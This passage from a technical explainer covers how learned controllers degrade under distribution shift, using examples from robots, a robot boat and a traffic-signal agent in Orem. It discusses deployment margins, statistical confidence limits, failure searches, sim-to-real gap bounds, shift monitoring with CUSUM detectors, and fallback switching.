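Robust training can also work without simulating the expected shift. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment* (2021), Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues trained simulated robots against an adversary that slightly altered the next state used in the learning updates. They then changed the robots' mass and the ground friction, which had both stayed fixed in training. Three of the five robots earned high returns over a wider range of mass and friction than after ordinary training, with little loss in the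 original conditions. The other two, HalfCheetah and a humanoid, showed no clear gain. No single adversary strength worked well for every robot.

Systems designed to handle many kinds of image change can have similar gaps. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) tests one such system on six kinds of image corruption absent from its training. In one task it scored between 852 and 862 under all six, but in another it scored 325 under defocus blur and at least 889 under the other five. Averaging over the six corruptions would largely hide this failure.

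Online adaptation changes the controller during use, as MetaLight does with a few more training steps. It works only if the data it collects reveal what has changed. *Real-World Deployment of Massively Parallel Sampling-Based MPC for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) shows how this can fail, although its controller plans by simulating many possible actions and does not use a learned policy. As a robot pushed an object, the controller compared eight simulations with different physical properties and gave more weight to those that matched the observed motion. This did not work for mass and friction. Simulated objects that were too heavy could seem to match the observations because they moved less, so the controller gave increasing weight to heavy objects and high friction. Adapting the distance at which the simulator registers contact worked better, because that distance directly affects when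 the object starts to move.

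## How should the shape of the curve set the margin for deployment?

Operators must choose a requirement, such as an average travel time of at most 1.5 times normal, before they can set a limit on shift. The *margin* is the gap between the largest shift they allow in operation and the smallest shift known to violate the requirement. Gain and phase margins are the special case in which the requirement is stability.

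The robot boat reached all 15 targets with up to 30% of its right thruster's power lost, and missed one at 50%. If its operators require all 15 and allow losses of up to 30%, the measured margin is 20 percentage points. The real margin could be much smaller, because nobody tested losses between 30% and 50%.

Nuclear engineers call a sudden failure of this kind a cliff edge effect. The 2022 safety glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies the term to severely abnormal conditions caused when a small deviation in a parameter or input abruptly moves a facility from one status to another. In its design requirements for reactors, the agency requires adequate margins against such effects. TECDOC-1791, an IAEA technical document on those requirements, notes that engineers are usually uncertain about both ends of the margin, the value a parameter will reach and the value at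 which the cliff begins. They don't always have to locate the cliff, as long as they can show that the margin is adequate. According to the document, cliff edges are more likely when one parameter affects many systems at once, as in a flood. For a traffic signal, the nearest equivalent is a rise in total volume, which adds load to every movement at once.

### Straight lines through curved data

The one-variable loop from the stability section shows how extrapolating from small shifts can go wrong. Its controller has a cost of 10 in training conditions. The cost rises to 11.05 when *a*, the share of a deviation that would remain after one step without control, increases by 0.01. If the limit is a cost of 30, a straight line through these two results reaches it when *a* has increased by 0.19. The actual cost reaches 30 at an increase of 0.068, and the loop becomes unstable at 0.10.

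Extrapolating from a plateau is even more misleading. The boat's success rate was the same at thrust losses of 0, 10 and 30%, so a line fitted to those results is flat and predicts no misses even with a dead thruster.

A steep initial drop causes the opposite problem. The simulated running robot kept only 16% of its return at a noise level of 0.10, the lowest nonzero level tested. If the controller must keep 80% of its original return, a straight line between the results at 0 and 0.10 suggests that noise of up to 0.024 is acceptable. But the return might already collapse at 0.01, and zero is the only tested level that meets the requirement. If ordinary sensor noise falls on the steep part of the curve, the controller has no margin, even though the curve flattens at higher noise levels.

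### The traffic study's threshold

Travel time has roughly doubled by the KS distance of 0.04 at which Tonguz and Taschin suggest withdrawing their agent, so the threshold marks a failure that has already happened. If the limit is 1.5 times normal travel time, and each 0.02 multiplies travel time by 1.42, the requirement breaks at

0.02 × ln 1.5 / ln 1.42 ≈ 0.023

A department that allows 0.04 has a negative margin of about −0.017.

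In one real hour in Orem, from 9 to 10 am, the KS distance was only 0.032, so the agent would have stayed in service even though travel time was three times its training value. The distance does not account for volume. At the study's average of 76% for each additional 500 vehicles, about 360 more vehicles would use up the whole allowance even if the mix stayed the same.

A monitor also has to measure the shift from a limited number of vehicles, so the shares in any one count will differ from the training shares by chance, even if the underlying pattern stays the same. The standard 5% critical value for the KS statistic, the distance that chance alone exceeds 5% of the time, is about 1.36/√n for n independent observations compared with a known reference. Tonguz and Taschin use the distance to measure the size of a shift, not to test for one, and they point out that the standard significance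 results apply to continuous data. For categories, the standard critical values are higher than necessary. The fourth column of the table below gives approximate critical values for the statistic they use, the largest difference in any one share, with eight equally busy movements. The last column shows how often a count would exceed that value if 0.023 of the traffic had shifted from one movement to another.

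| Counting period | Vehicles | Standard 5% value | 5% value for eight categories | Chance of detecting a shift of 0.023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 330 | 0.075 | 0.050 | About 1 in 6 |
| 15 minutes | 995 | 0.043 | 0.029 | About 1 in 2 |
| 60 minutes | 3,978 | 0.022 | 0.014 | Nearly certain |

The five-minute count can't reliably distinguish even a shift of 0.04, the proposed threshold, from chance. The hourly count can detect a shift of 0.023, but by then an hour's traffic has gone through the intersection. Real counts are also less regular than independent draws, because vehicles arrive in groups and traffic differs from day to day.

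Frequent testing makes the problem worse. With a 5% false alarm rate per count, a monitor that tests every five minutes would raise about 14 false alarms a day. Limiting the chance of any false alarm to 5% per day requires a threshold of about 0.077, but a shift that large would nearly quadruple travel time.

### Estimating the curve

To build a useful curve, engineers can start by listing physical causes of a shift, such as a closed lane, a school holiday or rain. Each cause changes the traffic in its own way, and they can then calculate the resulting distance. If they start from a distance, they must choose among many shifts of that size. There are 56 ways just to move 0.02 of the traffic from one of eight movements to another. Losses can vary widely between shifts of equal distance, so engineers need to test several at each distance, including those that add traffic to the busiest movements.

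The next step is to add tests where the slope changes. For the boat, a test at a 40% loss of thrust would show which half of the gap between 30 and 50% contains the first failure. Three tests, each in the middle of the remaining gap, would narrow it from 20 percentage points to 2.5. This works only if the controller, once it fails, also fails at every larger loss of thrust. The agent in Orem did worse both above and below its training volume, so it needs tests on both sides.

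An average can hide rare but serious failures. Suppose travel time is 75 seconds in 95 out of 100 scenarios and 600 seconds in the other five. The average is 101 seconds, which is within a limit of 1.5 times the normal 75 seconds, although five scenarios take eight times as long as they should. The result for the worst direction and a high percentile, such as the 99th, would both show these failures.

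Each point on the curve also needs a confidence limit. If a controller's true failure rate is ε, the probability of N independent runs without a failure is (1 − ε)ᴺ. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) uses this relation to determine how much a set of successful tests can guarantee. After 300 runs without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. At the same confidence level, the boat's 15 successes at a 30% loss of thrust are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%.

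The 300 runs must be independent draws from the conditions the engineer wants to cover. Three hundred simulations of a single traffic mix with shuffled departure times provide no evidence about other mixes. The results also apply only to the trained policy that was tested. The aircraft policies of Venkataraman and Seiler had similar training scores but very different stability margins, so a retrained network needs a new curve.

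### Searching for the smallest failure

Random tests are inefficient at finding rare failures. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, search for them deliberately. They write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on signals over time. For example, a simulated car's sideways position on a track and its speed must always stay below fixed limits. Each run gets a robustness value, which measures how far the run stayed from breaking the requirement and is negative if it broke it.

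Here, a deviation is a change δ in the system's parameters, such as the strength of the car's steering. A controller tolerates δ if no possible run under δ breaks the requirement. Its *tolerance* is the set of all deviations it tolerates. Calculating that set exactly is intractable because it requires ruling out failing runs for every combination of parameters, and the set can have any shape, including one with holes.

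Zhang and colleagues therefore use a two-layer search to look for the smallest deviation that causes a failure. The upper layer proposes a set of deviations. For each one, the lower layer searches over starting states or inputs for the run with the lowest robustness value. The upper layer then uses these values to propose deviations that are closer to the original parameters but still cause a failure. Both layers use CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that repeatedly samples candidates and shifts its sampling towards the best ones.

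They also tested a heuristic that compares the worst run under a deviation with the worst run under the original parameters. Two deviations of the simulated car were nearly equal in distance from the original parameters (0.190 and 0.184) and in robustness value (0.130 and 0.125). The similarity between the worst runs was 0.900 for the first deviation and 0.995 for the second. The heuristic favours the first because the car's behaviour changed more.

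The baselines were existing tools that search for a deviation and a failing run in a single layer. Each method searched three times per problem, using up to 10,000 simulations per search. The table gives the smallest distance at which each method found a failure. Each distance combines several rescaled parameters.

| System | Single layer | Two layers | Two layers with heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
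| Pole on a cart | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | None found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Car on a circle | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Car on a track | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control | Not possible with the tool | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

An unsuccessful search does not prove that a system is safe. For the lunar lander, the single-layer tool ran 30,000 simulations and found no failure, although one existed at a distance of 0.020. The values for the car on a circle fell by more than half from the first method to the last. A discovered failure sets an upper limit on the margin, and a better search can only lower that limit. The heuristic also missed closer failures in the last two systems, so it makes sense to run both versions and keep the smaller distance.

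The distances depend on how the parameters are scaled, so they do not rank the six controllers by robustness. There is no natural way to equate a change in wind with a change in gravity, or a change in a pole's mass with a change in its length. The criterion is also strict, because a single failing run meets it, however unlikely that run is. An engineer who finds such a run still has to estimate how often it would occur, for example with repeated random tests at that deviation.

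### Bounds on the gap between model and system

A search in a simulator can find the shifts that break a controller, but it can't measure how far the simulator is from the real system. A simulation-gap function γ(x, u) addresses part of this problem by bounding the difference between the next states that two models predict for every state x and control input u. A designer can then treat the gap as a bounded disturbance and look for a controller that works despite it.

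Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, train a neural network to provide this limit. They compare a simple mathematical model with a detailed simulator at a grid of states and inputs, and add an allowance for the points in between. The allowance depends on Lipschitz constants, which cap how quickly the difference can change between points. They estimate some of these constants from data. If, for example, a wheel starts to slip between two grid points, the estimates could be too low and the guarantee would fail. They also assume that the simulator has no randomness and closely resembles reality, so the guarantee doesn't cover the gap between the simulator and the real robot.

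Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) show in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* that randomness matters in practice. They ran a controller designed with an earlier version of the method 1,000 times in a simulator with random variation, and the simulated wheeled robot hit an obstacle in 44 runs. They then measured the gap between the model and the simulator's average next state, designed a new controller, and saw no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting position. By the formula for runs without a failure, this puts the collision rate from that position below about 0.3%.

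The theorem's guarantee is weaker, because it covers only the expected trajectory. A robot that swings 0.6 metres left in half its runs and 0.6 metres right in the other half has an average path straight down the middle, but it hits a wall of a one-metre-wide corridor in every run.

The published numbers are also difficult to reconcile with the theorem. Sangeerth and colleagues state an overall confidence of 95.95%, but their formula gives less than 60% with the variance limit and sample size they report. Their limit on the position gap is about 0.11 metres per step, but the robot can move at most 0.01 metres in the stated 0.01-second step, so no controller could correct a disturbance that large. Some of these values may be misprints, but for now the simulated runs are better evidence than the stated guarantee.

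Akella and colleagues measured the gap between a real four-legged robot and a simple model that can only move forward and turn. They checked the difference after each tenth of a second and kept the largest. With 300 samples, they could be 95% confident that at most 1% of further samples would exceed it. Controllers that passed tests in a simulator with disturbances of this size then worked on the robot without further tuning.

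If each step has a 1% chance of exceeding the limit, a run of 100 steps would have a 63% chance of exceeding it at least once if the steps were independent. The guarantee also requires that later samples come from the same distribution as the first ones. If the floor gets wet after the measurements, the distribution changes and the engineer has to measure again.

### Monitoring inputs or performance

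Tests before deployment can't cover every shift, so once the controller is running, operators also need to monitor its inputs, behaviour or results. An alarm on inputs can go off before any harm occurs, but changes that don't affect performance also set it off.

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, base the alarm on performance instead, counting a change in the environment as a shift only if it raises the robot's expected cost. For a drone that ignores colour, for example, extra clutter in a room should trigger the alarm but new paint should not. They first train a policy with a guaranteed upper limit on its expected cost in the training distribution. If the costs in use are too high to be consistent with that limit, the detector reports a shift. It can also report that conditions are no worse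 than in training, or that the evidence is insufficient. The method provides limits on false alarms and missed shifts, and in tests with a drone and a robot arm it needed only a handful of trials.

The number of trials needed to detect a harmful shift depends on the size of the loss and the tightness of the guaranteed limit. The limit is the average training cost plus an allowance that shrinks as the number of training environments grows. With 1,000 environments and 99% confidence, the allowance is at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy that fails in 5% of training environments therefore has a limit of at least 15%, so the detector can't be expected to detect a shift that doubles its failures to 10%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, gives a clear result after about 8 trials if the failure rate rises to 60%, and after about 150 if it rises to 25%.

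Results are often easier to monitor than inputs, as with the traffic signal. Suppose travel time normally averages 75 seconds, with a standard deviation of 40 seconds between vehicles. Vehicles in the same queue have similar delays, so 330 of them might provide only as much information as 33 independent ones. The five-minute average would then have a standard error of 7 seconds. A rise to 112 seconds would exceed five standard errors, whereas a five-minute count of the traffic mix would detect the corresponding shift only about once in six attempts. However, the rise appears only after the queues have grown.

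*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) follows the same principle for prediction models. Its method raises an alarm if the average loss in use exceeds the original loss by too much. It limits the probability of a false alarm, then tries to keep the delay short. But an average that starts on the first day can respond slowly. If the failure rate jumps from 5% to 30% after 1,000 runs, the overall average takes another 250 runs to reach 10%.

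Other recent methods look for signs of failure in the controller's behaviour. Many robot policies plan several actions ahead and update the plan as they go. *EVE* (2025) compares the action distributions of the old and new plans over the period both cover. The difference was larger in failed runs than in successful ones on six simulated tasks in which a mobile robot handles objects. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses a similar consistency check in a monitor called Sentinel, which engineers build from successful runs and a description of the task. A robot that stalls or steadily drifts away can still have consistent plans, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether the task is progressing.

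Some methods try to detect any change in the environment. The method in *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) needs neither a model of the environment nor a performance threshold. This makes it easy to apply, but without a threshold, an alarm does not show whether the change is harmful.

The department could also predict the traffic signal's performance loss by running the fixed policy in its simulator every 15 minutes on the latest traffic counts and checking the resulting travel time. Unlike a threshold on KS distance, this would account for both the mix and the volume. The prediction would still depend on random variation in the counts and on how well the simulator matches the street.

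### Detection delay

Detectors that accumulate evidence can respond sooner than those that wait for a full hour's count. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) detector adds up how far each new measurement lies above its normal value, subtracting a fixed allowance each time, so small deviations in the same direction build up. It raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a system for monitoring decisions by language models, combines CUSUM with a KS test on recent data. It sets each alarm level by simulation so that at most 5% of data streams without a shift raise a false alarm. The 5% limit applies to a whole stream instead of a single test, which avoids the problem of repeated tests.

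At the Orem intersection, a CUSUM detector on five-minute shares would need roughly 40 to 50 minutes to detect a shift of 0.023, with a false alarm every two or three days. This estimate uses a standard approximation and assumes that vehicles are independent.

The alarm has to come early enough to leave time for a response, which gives an upper limit on the alarm level:

alarm level ≤ breaking shift − (speed of the shift × total delay) − measurement error

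The total delay includes the time to detect the shift and hand over control. Between the training hour and 9–10 am, the KS distance in Orem grew by about 0.016 per hour. With a breaking shift of 0.023 and a one-hour delay, the alarm level could be at most 0.007 (0.023 − 0.016), even before subtracting measurement error. The KS distance computed from an hourly count exceeds 0.007 about 80% of the time when the underlying traffic pattern hasn't changed. So no practical alarm level on hourly KS distance would keep travel time within the limit of 1.5 times normal.

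### Fallback and return to service

An alarm helps only if something better can take over. Farid and colleagues suggest that a drone in unfamiliar conditions could switch to a very conservative policy or stop operating. A drone needs enough height and battery to land, and a robot that balances on two wheels falls if its controller stops. The fallback therefore has to work under the shifted conditions and from whatever state the robot is in when the fallback takes over.

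Engineers should also measure a degradation curve for the fallback controller. In Alsaqabi's tests with 15% more traffic, the learned controller still had far shorter delays than the actuated one, so withdrawing it at that point would have increased delays. In the study by Kwesiga and colleagues, the learned controller did better than actuated control on most movements at a difference of 0.216 but worse on two busy ones at 0.603, so a sensible switching point probably lies between those values. Without such a comparison for Orem, engineers can't tell whether withdrawing the agent at 0.04, or at any other distance, would shorten travel times.

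A learned controller that leaves and returns to service at the same threshold can switch back and forth when the shift is close to that threshold. A lower threshold for its return prevents this. Suppose the agent in Orem leaves service when the hourly KS distance exceeds 0.014 and returns when it falls below 0.007. Even with unchanged traffic, random variation would take it out of service after about 20 hourly counts on average. It would stay out for about five more, because only about one hourly count in five gives a distance below 0.007. If the department pools the counts for the same hour on four days, the chance of a distance below 0.007 rises to about 94%, but the agent stays out of service for at least four days.

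Performance can't be the only criterion for switching back to the learned controller, because that controller produces no results while the fallback is running. The department could run the learned controller in simulation on current traffic, or return it to the street for short supervised trials. A trial should start while queues are short, so that the fallback can clear any backlog if the learned controller fails again.
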